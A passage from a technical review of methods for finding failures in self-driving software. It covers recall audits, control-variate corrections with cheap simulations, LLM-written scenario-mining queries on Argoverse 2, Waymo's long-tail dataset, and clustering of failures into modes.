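A random audit avoids this problem. The developer takes the segments that the search did not select, simulates a random sample of them and scales up the number of failures. If the search selected 2,246 different segments, 42,665 remain. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 randomly chosen segments from this remainder fail:

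estimated missed failures = 5/1,000 × 42,665 ≈ 213

estimated recall = 230 / (230 + 213) ≈ 52%

The estimate is imprecise because it is based on only five failures. The 95% range for the number of missed failures is roughly 70 to 495, which puts recall between 32% and 77%. This range is much wider than the one from the importance sample, but it doesn't depend on the surrogate model correctly predicting where failures occur.

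A developer could also combine an audit with testing from the top of the ranked list, as in the earlier example with Zoox's hardest-first rule. On the Waymo data, simulating the top 2,246 segments would find about 359 failures, and an audit of 1,000 other segments would find about 2 more. This would take 1,000 more simulations than BAMS's importance sample and find over 130 more failures, but the estimated total would have a standard error of about 14%, compared with 9% for BAMS.

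Lawyers face the same problem when they search millions of documents for those relevant to a case. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) shows how small audits can mislead them. In one example, a search returns 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant documents, a recall of 25%. If reviewers check 100 returned documents and 100 unreturned ones, their estimates of recall average 31%. Occasionally they find nothing relevant among the unreturned documents and estimate a recall of 100%. Webber points out that such overestimates give people who evaluate their own searches an incentive to keep their samples small. In the driving example, an audit of 100 segments would find no failures about 60% of the time.

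A developer can guard against this by reporting a bound along with the estimate. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) gives exact bounds that hold for any sample size. The method finds the largest number of missed failures that could plausibly have produced so few in the audit. With 5 failures in 1,000, the developer can be 95% confident that it missed at most about 445, and so that recall is at least 34%. Even with no failures in 1,000, up to about 127 could remain, and the lower bound on recall would be only 64%.

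Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also prove that results from the selected segments alone can't provide such a guarantee. Two archives could have identical results for the selected segments, even if none of the other segments fail in one archive and all of them fail in the other. No calculation based only on those results could tell the two archives apart. This argument doesn't apply to an importance sample, because it can include any segment, but it offers little protection for segments whose chance of selection is close to zero.

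Proving high recall takes many simulations. A developer who has found 230 failures and wants to show a recall of at least 90% has to rule out 26 or more missed failures. For 95% confidence, this means auditing about 4,640 of the remaining segments without finding any failures, which takes twice as many simulations as the search used. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive a lower bound showing that even an audit that adapts to its results would need at least 1,480 simulations on average to succeed 95% of the time when nothing is missing. The bound makes no assumptions about where failures occur. A developer could audit fewer segments by trusting the surrogate model, but then the guarantee would depend on the model that the audit was supposed to check.

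The audit also has to stay separate from the search. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require developers to fix the selection before they look at the audit results. If developers use failures from the audit to improve the model and then select segments again, they need a new random sample to measure the new selection's recall. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns of a similar error in document review, where the same sample is often used both to decide when to stop and to report the final recall. A developer who kept searching until the audit showed 90% recall would tend to stop when chance had made the estimate too high. A second random sample, simulated only after the search ended, would give a fair estimate.

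## Using a cheap test to choose what goes into an expensive one

The low-compute simulations in BAMS are a smaller version of the full test, run in the same simulator. Often, though, the low-compute test is of a different kind, such as a simple simulator used to predict what would happen in a more realistic one or on the road. Some segments will then fail only in the simple simulator and others only in the realistic one, and repeating the simple simulation won't show which.

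Parashar and colleagues, at MIT and NVIDIA, treat failures in the cheap test as biased evidence about the target system, the one whose failures the developer wants to find. They correct for the bias with a limited number of tests on the target system and steer the search toward segments unlike those already tested.

### Correcting an average with a second test

The correction is based on control variates, a standard statistical technique. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use it to estimate average performance. The developer runs both tests on n segments and only the cheap test on k others, then calculates

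estimate = average target result + β × (average cheap result on the k extra segments − average cheap result on the n paired segments)

If the paired segments look safer than the extra ones in the cheap test, they were probably an easy sample, so the correction raises the estimated risk. If the cheap test is always too pessimistic by the same amount, the error doesn't affect the estimate, because it cancels when the developer subtracts one cheap-test average from the other.

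The factor β determines how much the cheap test counts:

β = k/(k + n) × covariance of the cheap and target results / variance of the cheap results

With this choice,

variance of the estimate = (variance of the target results / n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between the two tests. Even unlimited cheap tests can't reduce the variance by more than ρ². A correlation of 0.9 allows a reduction of up to 81%, but a correlation of 0.5 allows only 25%.

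Luo and colleagues compared real driving with an NVIDIA simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. They had both real and simulated results for 138 intersection events, and they simulated 781 more. The real and simulated values for the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and the correction reduced the variance by 83%, giving a precision that would otherwise have required 807 real events. In an experiment with a four-legged robot, the correlation was 0.07 and the variance hardly changed.

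When the correlation between the two tests is weak, a small network can be trained to predict the expensive test's result from the cheap test's results and features of the scene. Its predictions then replace the cheap test's results in the correction. On nuPlan intersections, with a cheap simulation used to estimate results in a more realistic one, the plain correction reduced the variance by up to 22%, and the trained network increased this to 35%.

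A failure rate is the average of ones for failures and zeros for passes, so a developer could also estimate it this way, but the gain is small when failures are rare. Suppose 1% of segments fail and a cheap test flags 5% of the archive, including 80% of the failures. BAMS ranked Waymo's segments about this well. The correlation between being flagged and failing is then 0.35, and the correction reduces the variance by at most 12%. BAMS reduced the variance by a factor of about five by using its ranking to choose which segments to simulate. Control variates are more useful when the developer can't choose the tests, as with ordinary road driving. Luo and colleagues assume that all samples are random and acknowledge that an average can hide poor performance in rare conditions.

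### Estimating the risk of a single segment

To choose segments, Parashar and colleagues apply the same correction locally. For each candidate x, they take a neighborhood of similar segments and calculate

μ(x) = (1/n) × sum over n neighbors of (ŷ − β × y) + (1/k) × sum over k other neighbors of (β × y)

Here y is a neighbor's result on the cheap test, and ŷ is the target result that a surrogate model predicts for that neighbor. The method needs predictions because few, if any, of the neighbors have had the target test. In the nuPlan experiment, the surrogate is a small neural network trained on the target tests run so far.

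For example, suppose scores run from 0 to 1, higher scores are more dangerous, and a segment counts as a predicted failure at 0.5. The surrogate predicts an average of 0.40 for 4 neighbors, whose cheap results average 0.30. Another 12 neighbors have an average cheap result of 0.50. If the predicted target score rises by 0.8 for each unit of cheap score, β is 12/16 × 0.8 = 0.6, and

μ(x) = 0.40 + 0.6 × (0.50 − 0.30) = 0.52

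The surrogate alone would have put the candidate below the threshold, but the corrected estimate puts it just above.

Parashar and colleagues point out that the correction reduces random error in the local average but does not remove the surrogate's bias. If the surrogate wrongly predicts safety throughout a neighborhood, μ(x) will also be too low. The estimate also describes the neighborhood more than the segment, so one dangerous segment among many safe ones gets a low estimate unless the neighborhood is small. A small neighborhood, however, contains fewer results to average. For embeddings that vary continuously, Parashar and colleagues propose using smaller neighborhoods where the surrogate's predictions change quickly.

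### Moving beyond the tested region

The second part of the method favors segments outside the regions already tested. It groups the tested segments into clusters, then uses distances between embeddings to estimate which cluster, if any, each untested segment belongs to and whether testing that segment would extend the tested region. The coverage term is the mutual information between the two, or how much knowing one would reduce uncertainty about the other. It is low for a segment deep inside a cluster and higher for one near the edge.

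Parashar and colleagues intend the term to favor very distant segments too, but the published formulas don't do this. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about which cluster a segment belongs to, and that uncertainty is small for a very distant segment because it almost certainly belongs to a new cluster. With a single existing cluster, the highest possible value is 0.53 bits at twice the cluster's typical radius and 0.004 bits at four times that radius. A search using the formulas as written would expand the tested region outward from its edges and reach isolated segments late. BAMS has the same weakness.

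In principle, the method picks the segment with the highest sum of μ(x) and the coverage term. In practice, Parashar and colleagues apply the two parts one after the other:

1. Run the target test on some random segments and train the surrogate on the results.
2. Rank the untested segments by the coverage term and keep a shortlist from the top.
3. Run the cheap test on the shortlist, calculate μ(x), and keep the segments at or above the failure threshold.
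4. Group these into as many clusters as the batch has places, and take the segment closest to the center of each.
5. Run the target test on the batch, retrain the surrogate, and repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

If the shortlist is short, the method chooses only among unfamiliar segments, while a long one makes the choice depend mostly on predicted risk. Step 4 keeps a batch from filling up with near-copies of one predicted failure.

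### The nuPlan experiment

Parashar and colleagues compared methods for choosing segments to test in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's decisions move the car. The less demanding test was open-loop playback, where the recorded drive continues whatever the planner decides. They represented each segment as an embedding of 384 numbers and counted it as a failure if its time to collision fell below 0.3 seconds in closed loop. Each method started with 20 random segments and chose 150 more in batches of five. They repeated the experiment with four random seeds.

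| Method | Share of tested segments that failed | Approximate failures in 170 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.23 | 39 |
| BNN-C (worst predicted segments, spread over clusters) | 0.24 | 41 |
| BAMS | 0.27 | 46 |
| New method | 0.32 | 54 |

The paper's headline claim is that its method finds up to twice as many failures as other methods. On nuPlan, it found 1.4 times as many as random choice and 1.2 times as many as BAMS. The published spread between seeds is about 0.01, but random samples of 170 would normally differ by about 0.03 by chance alone. Using 0.03, the lead over BAMS is about two standard errors, so the difference is likely but not certain to be real.

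Failures were also common. About one in four random tests found one, so even a perfect method could have found only 4.3 times as many as random choice. At the Waymo experiment's 1% failure rate, 170 random tests would find fewer than two failures on average, leaving the surrogate far less to learn from.

The experiment also doesn't show that the cheap test helped. When Parashar and colleagues set β to zero, which removes the cheap results from the estimate, the share of failures rose from 0.32 to 0.35, a difference small enough to be chance. The coverage score, which is the average distance between the embeddings of the failures found, fell slightly from 0.98 to 0.95. This score doesn't count failure modes. The lead over BAMS must therefore come from other parts of the method.

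Parashar and colleagues explain that the open-loop results had a correlation of only about 0.15 with the surrogate's predictions in the failing regions, so β was close to zero anyway. By the variance formula, a correlation this weak can reduce the variance by about 2%. One likely reason for the weak correlation is that open-loop playback returns the car to its recorded path at every step, so small planning errors can't build up into a collision. The surrogate may also have been part of the problem, since poor predictions can correlate weakly even with the results of a good test. Luo and colleagues compared the two kinds of nuPlan simulation directly and found a correlation of 0.43 for whether the time to collision fell below one second at intersections.

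### A better cheap test

The cheap test helped more in an experiment on KITTI, a set of real driving recordings with a synthetic copy. The target failures were vehicle detection errors in the real recordings, and the cheap test used the copy. The correlation was about 0.5. The table compares the full method with versions that omit some of its parts.

| Version | Share failing | Share failing severely | Coverage score |
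|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| Extra surrogate predictions instead of the cheap test | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Coverage term only | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.91 |
| No coverage term | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.60 |
| No coverage term or clustering within batches | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.48 |

The method found about 70% more failures with the cheap test than with the same number of extra surrogate predictions. The surrogate's failure recall, the share of true failures that it predicted to be failures, also rose from 0.18 to 0.49. Unlike segment recall, this measures the surrogate's predictions rather than the failures that the search found.

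Testing a synthetic copy of a segment can add information that more predictions from the surrogate can't. If the embedding leaves out something that causes failures, such as the lighting, the surrogate can't learn its effect however many predictions it makes. The synthetic copy may include the lighting, so testing it can reveal the danger.

The last two rows show that the method found more failures without the coverage term, but they were more alike and a smaller share were severe. The severe shares are so small that differences of 0.01 are weak evidence. As with Zoox's hardest-first rule, the version that found the most failures had the least coverage. However, the coverage term can also increase the number of failures found. In a simulated robot-arm task with only pass-or-fail results, a version without the term did about as well as random choice because it depended on the failures in its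 first 10 tests.

### Does BAMS scale badly?

Parashar and colleagues blame the weaker performance of BAMS on the difficulty of scaling Gaussian processes, but 170 simulations alone are unlikely to be a problem. Fitting a Gaussian process involves inverting a matrix with one row per simulation, which takes milliseconds for 170 rows. Sinha and colleagues used only tens of simulations because developers repeat the search often and have a limited budget each time.

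The length of the embedding is a more plausible cause, since Sinha and colleagues had to compress theirs. The new method's neural network learns its own compression during training, passing the 384 numbers through layers of 96, 24 and 6. If BAMS had to work with all 384 numbers, the lack of compression explains some of the gap.

The comparison also counts failures among the segments each method chose to test. For BAMS, these are only the segments from the first stage, which is designed to find uncertain results rather than failures. A fairer comparison would include BAMS's second stage in the same total budget, or compare how well each method ranks the untested segments.

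An experiment with a four-legged robot was closer to the conditions BAMS was designed for, with 30 tests, each described by three numbers. About 60% of the tests chosen by the new method failed, compared with 50% for BAMS, each with an uncertainty of 10 percentage points over two seeds. The difference was clearer for the most severe failures, which made up 20% of the new method's tests and none of those chosen by BAMS. Parashar and colleagues observe that BAMS concentrated its tests near the failure threshold, as its acquisition rule is meant to do. This makes it poorly suited to a developer looking for the worst failures.

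These experiments therefore support choosing the new method to find failures when the budget is 170 tests, the embeddings are long and the failure rate is high. They don't show which method would find more failures for a developer with 50 simulations and a 1% failure rate.

### False failures in replayed traffic

Simulation with replayed traffic is another common test that takes little compute. *AETHER* compares it with simulation in which traffic reacts: each recorded vehicle keeps to its original path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes. The researchers ran four planners in 656 pairs of simulated drives, each pair with the same recorded vehicles and starting positions. They counted a collision as the planner's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

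| Drives with a collision | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Not the planner's fault | 195 | 9 |
| The planner's fault | 113 | 139 |
| Share that were the planner's fault | 37% | 94% |

In nearly all the collisions in the first row, a replayed vehicle hit the planner's car from behind, and only 6% followed hard braking. *AETHER* also concludes that replay undercounts the collisions that planners cause. The increase from 113 to 139 is about 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 10, so it may be due to chance. The reactive version also adds vehicles when traffic near the car is thin, so there are more vehicles for the planner to hit.

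If a developer used replay to choose segments for a more realistic simulator and counted every collision, almost two-thirds of the list would be collisions that weren't the planner's fault. Ignoring rear-end collisions by faster vehicles would remove most of these without any new simulation. The remaining segments may still not be the right ones, because two tests can give similar totals but different results on individual segments. The reactive results are also uncertain, because about 36% of the collisions blamed on the planner happened after the car had moved too far from the recorded drive for the researchers to trust the simulated camera images. The researchers also haven't tested whether the reactive traffic behaves like real drivers.

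The effect of reactive traffic varies with the planner and the kind of driving. *Dash2Sim* (Ghosh, Pittaluga and colleagues, 2026) tested planners in road work zones reconstructed from dashcam videos. Switching from replayed to reactive traffic lowered the collision rate of Diffusion Planner from 51.8% to 39.1% and that of a hybrid version of Pluto from 4.7% to 1.6%, while PlanTF stayed at 4.3%. The hybrid Pluto was therefore slightly worse than PlanTF with replayed traffic but clearly better with reactive traffic. Most of the difficulty came from the layout of the work zones, and removing the moving road users had little effect on the planners' overall scores.

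Whether a cheap test is good enough also depends on the failure. In *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, Topan, Anand and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for an obstacle that isn't there. Open-loop playback is enough to find this fault, because the unnecessary braking command is itself the failure, and playback costs orders of magnitude less than closed-loop simulation. For unprotected turns, they call for closed-loop simulation with realistic sensor data, because other road users respond to what the car does. They check a simulator by re-running a real drive with the same software and comparing the results. Repeating this check over many drives also produces the paired results that a developer needs to calculate β.

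## Searching driving logs by description

A developer can also choose segments by searching the recordings for a described traffic situation. For example, after Waymo's cars failed to stop for school buses in Austin, an engineer might have wanted every recorded encounter with a parked school bus. Waymo's difficulty score ranks segments by predicted failure, so it could rank many of those encounters low. Searching by description requires no failure labels or simulation, but the developer has to know which situation to look for.

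### Hand-written queries

Engineers first wrote such searches as programs. *Rekall* (Fu, Crichton and colleagues, 2019) describes a software library for searching video this way. A query combines labels produced by other models, such as a car's position in each frame, into larger events. To find empty parking spaces in video from a fixed camera, the program treats the position of each car present at the start as a parking space. It then removes the times when a car or truck fills the space and keeps the gaps that last at least four minutes.

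A self-driving company used Rekall to search its logs for traffic lights that changed in quick succession and for turns by nearby vehicles. It sent the matching images to human labelers, who could tell whether the software had misread the light or the car had encountered something unusual, such as a flashing yellow light. Fu and colleagues do not report how many of these events the queries missed.

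They acknowledge that query writers have to tune distance and overlap thresholds by hand, and that a query fails where the underlying labels are missing. Writing queries also takes programming skill. Eight students each wrote the parking query after an hour of training, and their queries' average precision (a score for ranked results) ranged from 0% to 78%. After an expert made small corrections, seven of the eight queries scored above 94%.

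### From a sentence to a program

A large language model can now write the program from an ordinary sentence. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this with 10,000 queries over 1,000 recordings from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. Each recording, or log, lasts 15 to 20 seconds, about as long as a run segment. A system has to decide whether the described situation occurs in a log, when it occurs and which objects are involved.

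Their own method, RefProg, gives the language model a library of 28 functions for properties such as turning, changing lanes or being near another object. A search for jaywalking pedestrians would go through these steps:

1. A tracking model processes the lidar and camera data. For each object it produces a track, which lists the object's type, position, size and heading over time. RefProg keeps the 200 pedestrian tracks with the highest total confidence.
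2. The language model receives the description, the object types, the function documentation and some examples. The prompt asks it to avoid false matches, and to write a program even if the functions can't fully express the description.
3. The language model writes a program. In simplified form, a suitable one is:

```
peds = get_objects_of_category("PEDESTRIAN")
in_road = on_road(peds)
off_crossing = scenario_not(at_pedestrian_crossing)(peds)
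jaywalking = scenario_and([in_road, off_crossing])
```

4. The computer runs the program on the tracks. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road from second 4 to second 9 and within a meter of a marked crossing until second 6. The program returns that pedestrian's track for seconds 6 to 9.
5. RefProg discards tracks that last only a single moment and extends very short matches to 1.5 seconds, so that flickering detections don't break up an event.

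The program is a rough translation of the sentence, so it would also return a road worker or a driver stepping out of a parked car. If the tracking model missed the pedestrian, the program would return nothing, however well the language model had translated the request.

Programs also produced 9,880 of the benchmark's 10,000 queries. Davidson and colleagues had a language model combine the 28 functions into programs and describe each one in words. They then ran the programs on human-checked tracks and reviewed the matches. People wrote the other 120 queries for events that the functions could not easily express. The benchmark therefore favors RefProg, because nearly every query can be expressed with RefProg's own functions. Engineers would often search for things these functions don't cover. For example, RefProg can't handle queries about weather or lighting.

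### What the scores measure

The main score, HOTA-Temporal, measures whether a system finds the right objects at the right times:

HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy)

Detection accuracy falls when the system misses objects or returns wrong ones, and association accuracy falls when it confuses one object with another over time. The benchmark averages the result over 19 levels of strictness about how closely an object's position must match the true one. It counts an object only while the description applies to it.

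A second score, balanced accuracy, ignores which object the system picked:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of true matches returned + share of non-matches rejected)

The benchmark calculates this score for individual moments and for whole logs. A search that returns everything scores 50%. The whole-log score matters most for choosing segments to simulate, because its first term is the recall of described situations.

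Returning every human-checked track gives a HOTA-Temporal of 13.3. RefProg scored 64.8 with those tracks and 50.1 with the best automatic ones. Faulty programs therefore lowered its score by about 35 points even with nearly perfect tracks, and tracking errors lowered it by another 15. Comparing images of each object with the description, without a program, scored only 17.2.

Davidson and colleagues ran a public challenge on the benchmark in 2025, and a second one followed in 2026. The table lists the leading entries and the baselines.

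| Year | System | HOTA-Temporal | Balanced accuracy, moments | Balanced accuracy, logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Zeekr UMCV | 53.4 | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| 2025 | Mi3 UCM | 52.4 | 77.5% | 65.8% |
| 2025 | ZXH | 52.1 | 76.1% | 66.5% |
| 2025 | RefProg (baseline) | 50.1 | 74.6% | 71.8% |
| 2026 | HYU_OASIS | 38.5 | 74.3% | 77.1% |
| 2026 | MTL | 37.0 | 75.5% | 80.8% |
| 2026 | AutoMine | 36.4 | 77.2% | 76.3% |
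| 2026 | RefProg (baseline) | 26.3 | 68.1% | 70.5% |
| 2026 | SM-Agent (baseline) | 23.3 | 67.0% | 67.7% |

Scores from 2025 and 2026 are not directly comparable. RefProg's score fell from 50.1 to 26.3, and SM-Agent, which won in 2025 under the team name Zeekr UMCV, fell from 53.4 to 23.3. Either the test or the way the organizers ran the baselines must have changed. Compared with RefProg in the same year, the 2025 leaders were better at locating objects but worse at deciding whether a log contained the situation, and the 2026 leaders were better at both.

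Balanced accuracy still doesn't predict how useful a search would be on a real archive. In the benchmark, 79% of the pairs of query and log are matches, but an interesting situation may occur in only one log out of 1,000. In an archive of 100,000 logs with 100 matches, a search that returns 81% of the matches and rejects 81% of the other logs would return 81 true matches and about 19,000 false ones. A search that returns 62% of the matches and rejects 99.9% of the other logs also has a balanced accuracy of 81%, but it would return 62 true matches and about 100 false ones, few enough for a person to review in an afternoon.

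### What improved, and which errors remain

The largest gains came from better functions and from looking at the camera images. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, added one component at a time and measured HOTA-Temporal on the validation set:

| Version | HOTA-Temporal | Balanced accuracy, logs |
|---|---|---|
| Program written in one attempt | 22.1 | 68.0% |
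| + repaired tracks | 24.0 | 71.6% |
| + better functions, including questions about images | 31.5 | 77.0% |
| + revision after running the program | 34.0 | 80.0% |
| + careful rewording of the query | 35.0 | 79.8% |

The new functions evaluate motion over several frames instead of one, which makes them less sensitive to noisy tracks. For details the tracks don't include, such as the state of a traffic light or whether the road is wet, AutoMine uses a vision-language model to answer questions about the images.

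In the revision step, AutoMine runs the program on real logs and gives the language model a summary of the results. Cao and colleagues found that programs repeatedly picked the wrong type of object, set thresholds so strict that nothing matched, or reversed a relationship. With the relationship reversed, a search for pedestrians in front of a vehicle returns the vehicle. The rewording step guards against changes of meaning, such as replacing "stopped" with "parked".

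Before running any program, *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) splits each log into overlapping three-second windows and keeps the five whose images best match the description. This raised HOTA-Temporal from 40.2 to 48.3 on the validation set. Adding examples of correct programs raised it to 51.3, and adding a final model that checks each track against the description raised it to 53.1. The baseline of 40.2 is far above Cao and colleagues' 22.1, so the gains are comparable only within each study.

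The filter also cut the time to run one query on one log from 43 to 24 seconds with one of the language models. At that rate, one query over Zoox's 800,000 segments would still take about 226 days on a single graphics processor. A developer could save some of this time by writing the program once and running it on every log.

Filtering can also remove true matches, and later steps can't recover them. *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026) used a vision-language model to check each result and discarded those the model did not confirm. The system scored slightly higher than RefProg on HOTA-Temporal (27.9 compared with 26.3) but had lower balanced accuracy for logs (69.3% compared with 70.5%). The accuracy may have been lower because the check rejected real events along with false ones.

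Tracking errors also remain. Cao and colleagues list missed objects, false objects, tracks that break into pieces and tracks that jump from one object to another. AutoMine repairs some of these by reconnecting compatible pieces and tracking backward in time.

### How Waymo mined its long-tail dataset

Waymo searched by description on a much larger scale to build a public test set of rare situations. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the set, which has 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each. Waymo's software had already labeled the logs with detected objects, tracks, map features and predicted movements. Xu and colleagues wrote rules that used these labels for most of their 11 categories. The table paraphrases what they looked for in ten of the categories, and the eleventh holds everything else.

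| Category | Situations sought |
|---|---|
| Construction | Road closures that change the route, workers directing traffic, damaged surfaces |
| Intersections | Unprotected turns in heavy traffic, complex stop-sign encounters, drivers breaking traffic rules, cable cars |
| Pedestrians | People who are hard to see, or who behave unexpectedly or unsafely |
| Cyclists | Riders losing control, groups of riders |
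| Cut-ins | Oncoming vehicles crossing the car's path, aggressive moves from the next lane |
| Foreign objects | Animals, dangerous debris, floods, roadside fires |
| Multi-lane roads | Passing blocked vehicles, freeway merges, other vehicles coming too close |
| Single-lane roads | Overtaking on narrow roads, open car doors |
| Special vehicles | Emergency vehicles that block the road or require the car to pull over |
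| Spotlight | Rare objects found by searching with Gemini, Google's multimodal model |

People then reviewed the matches and removed ordinary driving. Xu and colleagues report how much each stage kept in a case study of recent logs:

| Stage | Miles | Share of the driving searched |
|---|---|---|
| Driving searched | 6,391,012 | 100% |
| Kept by the automated search | 6,888 | 0.11% |
| Kept after human review | about 2,070 | 0.03% |

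The automated search therefore had a precision of about 30%. Its recall is unknown because the reviewers saw only the 6,888 miles it returned and could not find matches it had missed. The 0.03% is the share that passed both stages. Xu and colleagues use it as the frequency of such situations in daily driving, but the true frequency is higher if the search missed anything.

An audit like the one described for failing segments could estimate the search's recall. If the search had found only half of the rare driving, the 6.38 million miles it rejected would contain another 2,070 miles of it, or about one mile in 3,100. A reviewer who watched 10,000 of the rejected miles at 35 miles per hour would spend 286 hours and find about three miles of rare driving.

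### Retrieving rare objects when the total is known

*SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026) made recall measurable by having annotators inspect all 423,798 images from 11 driving datasets and mark 90 rare types of object and scene, including wheelchairs, deer and fog. The work took eight months and, at more than a minute per image, over 7,000 hours.

Embacher and colleagues then used existing models to rank the test images for each type. One of their measures, R-precision, is the share of relevant images that appear in the top K results, where K is the total number of relevant images. This corresponds to recall at a retention of 1 in the Waymo experiment, with relevant images in place of failing segments. The best model, NARADIO, averaged 17.9% using text queries. At that rate, about 9 of a type's 50 relevant images would appear in the top 50 results.

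Mean average precision, the benchmark's main measure, covers the whole ranking. At each relevant image, it takes the share of results up to that point that are relevant, then averages these shares over the images and types. NARADIO scored 14.3% with text queries and 8.3% with example pictures. Its text score was 17.2% for vehicles but 4.1% for signs, which tend to be small in the image. The wrong results were often related to the search. A search for medical staff returned ambulances, one for open hoods returned cars with open trunks or doors, and one for fog returned dirty windshields.

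Training a different model, BLIP2, on the annotated images raised its R-precision from 11.9% to 15.6%. These scores come from single images, so they don't measure how well a model finds events that depend on motion, such as cut-ins. They suggest that a developer who reviews only the top of a model's ranked results will miss most of the rare objects in an archive.

Embacher and colleagues also warn against measuring retrieval on datasets that have already been filtered. The filter may have removed the hardest examples, and recovering them requires searching the discarded images again. A test set like Waymo's has the same limitation when used to compare search methods.

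### A described situation is not a failure

Recall in these searches is the share of described situations that a search returns, which can differ greatly from segment recall. Suppose an archive of 100,000 segments contains 200 failures and 1,000 cut-ins, and 60 of the failures happen in cut-ins. A search that returns 900 of the cut-ins and nothing else has 90% recall for cut-ins. If failures are equally common in the returned and missed cut-ins, the results contain 54 failures, so segment recall is 27% and precision is 6%. That is 30 times as many failures as 900 random segments would contain on average.

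The missed cut-ins may also be the more dangerous ones, because an object that the tracking model loses in the archive may be hard for the car's own software to detect. If 30 of the 60 cut-in failures were among the 100 missed segments, segment recall would fall to 15% while the recall of cut-ins stayed at 90%. Tracking after the drive reduces this problem because it can use more computing power than the car had, as well as later frames.

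Planners handle many retrieved situations without trouble. In *Is Your Trajectory Displacement Safe in Long-tail?*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested three planners on 151 scenes from Waymo's long-tail dataset. They compared each planned path with an expert's and checked whether the difference introduced a new threat, from a list of 32 kinds of unsafe or poor driving. The planners introduced no new threats in 35%, 47% and 49% of the scenes, and introduced threats in the collision category in 9% to 17%. The full dataset probably has a larger share of easy scenes, because Sun and colleagues removed those in which the expert held a constant speed.

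The more serious limitation is that a developer can't search for a failure nobody has thought of. For example, an update might make a car brake too late on an empty, gently curving road, which no list of dangerous situations would include. A search by description would find this fault only by accident. Random testing could find it eventually, and an adaptive method such as BAMS could find it sooner if the safety score on that road began to drop.

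### Test sets that outlast a software version

The argument for searching by description is that it produces named test sets that people can review and that don't depend on one software version. If a pedestrian in the recording stepped into the road outside a crossing, that stays true when the planner changes, and a reviewer can confirm it by watching the segment. With a high difficulty score, a reviewer can only judge whether the segment looks hard.

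Choosing segments by description makes comparisons between versions fairer because the test set isn't built from one planner's failures. The hard test set that Cheng and colleagues built that way was biased against the planner they used. The results are also easier to explain to a regulator, since a developer can report how often the car passed in encounters with emergency vehicles or with cyclists who lost control.

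Sun and colleagues provide some evidence that situations chosen this way are hard for more than one planner. The scenes in which two planners introduced threats overlapped by 73%. If overlap is the number of scenes in both sets divided by the number in either, unrelated failures would overlap by about 40%, given the planners' rates of 65% and 51%. In another benchmark, NAVSIM, the scenes in which five planners scored zero overlapped by only 17% to 44%. Those failures were probably rarer, which by itself would lower the overlap.

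The independence is only partial, because the search results depend on the tracking model, the program's thresholds and the language model that wrote the program. Searching with the same sentence a year later may return different segments. A developer can avoid this by having people review the results once and then keeping the set fixed, as Waymo did with its 4,021 segments.

Descriptions can also cover hazards missing from the input to a learned score, as smoke was at Zoox. Waymo's list includes roadside fires, and an engineer could search the camera images directly for smoke. If a random test reveals an unexpected failure, an engineer can also describe the situation, retrieve similar segments and simulate them to see how widespread the fault is.

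## Counting distinct failure modes and estimating those still missing

Suppose an archive contains ten failing segments. In seven, the car brakes too late when another vehicle cuts in; in two, it scrapes a parked car; and in one, it hits a cyclist. One search finds all seven late-braking segments and one of the parked-car segments. A second search finds three segments, one of each kind.

| | Segments found | Segment recall | Failure modes found | Mode recall |
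|---|---|---|---|---|
| First search | 8 of 10 | 80% | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Second search | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 of 3 | 100% |

An engineer fixing the software would usually prefer the second result, because a seventh example of late braking adds little to the first six. However, the second search gives only one example of each fault, which may not be enough to find the cause.

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a pool of simulated drives assembled to contain useful failures, duplicates and simulator errors. The 100 drives with the highest realism scores included 70 valid failures from three of the six failure modes, while 100 drives chosen for variety included only 47 valid failures but covered all six modes. However, the labels used to measure variety included the failure mode, which a real search would not have.

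Failures have to be grouped into modes before anyone can calculate mode recall. A simulator's output can show that a car came within 0.43 seconds of a collision, but not which failure mode the event belongs to.

### Grouping failures by the events before the crash

*Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) groups simulated highway collisions by what the two cars did beforehand. It generates traffic instead of replaying recordings, but the grouping needs only the cars' positions, speeds and lane changes, which a re-simulated recording also provides.

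They first remove near-duplicate failures. For each failure, they list the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the last eight time steps before the collision, which gives 24 numbers. If the distance between two lists is below a threshold, they keep only one of the failures. They set the threshold using about 100 examples they had labeled by hand as similar or different.

They then sort the remaining failures into modes:

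1. Give each time step a code for what happens in it. For example, 6 means that the other car cuts in ahead, 7 that it slows down in the same lane, 0 that nothing on the list happens, and 999 that the cars collide.
2. Compare two failures by their Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one list of codes into the other.
3. Link each failure to the failures most similar to it, with stronger links for smaller distances.
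4. Run the Leiden algorithm, which looks for groups with many strong links inside them and few links between them. Each group counts as a failure mode.

For each of the two driving programs they tested, this reduced about 200 distinct failures to about 12 modes.

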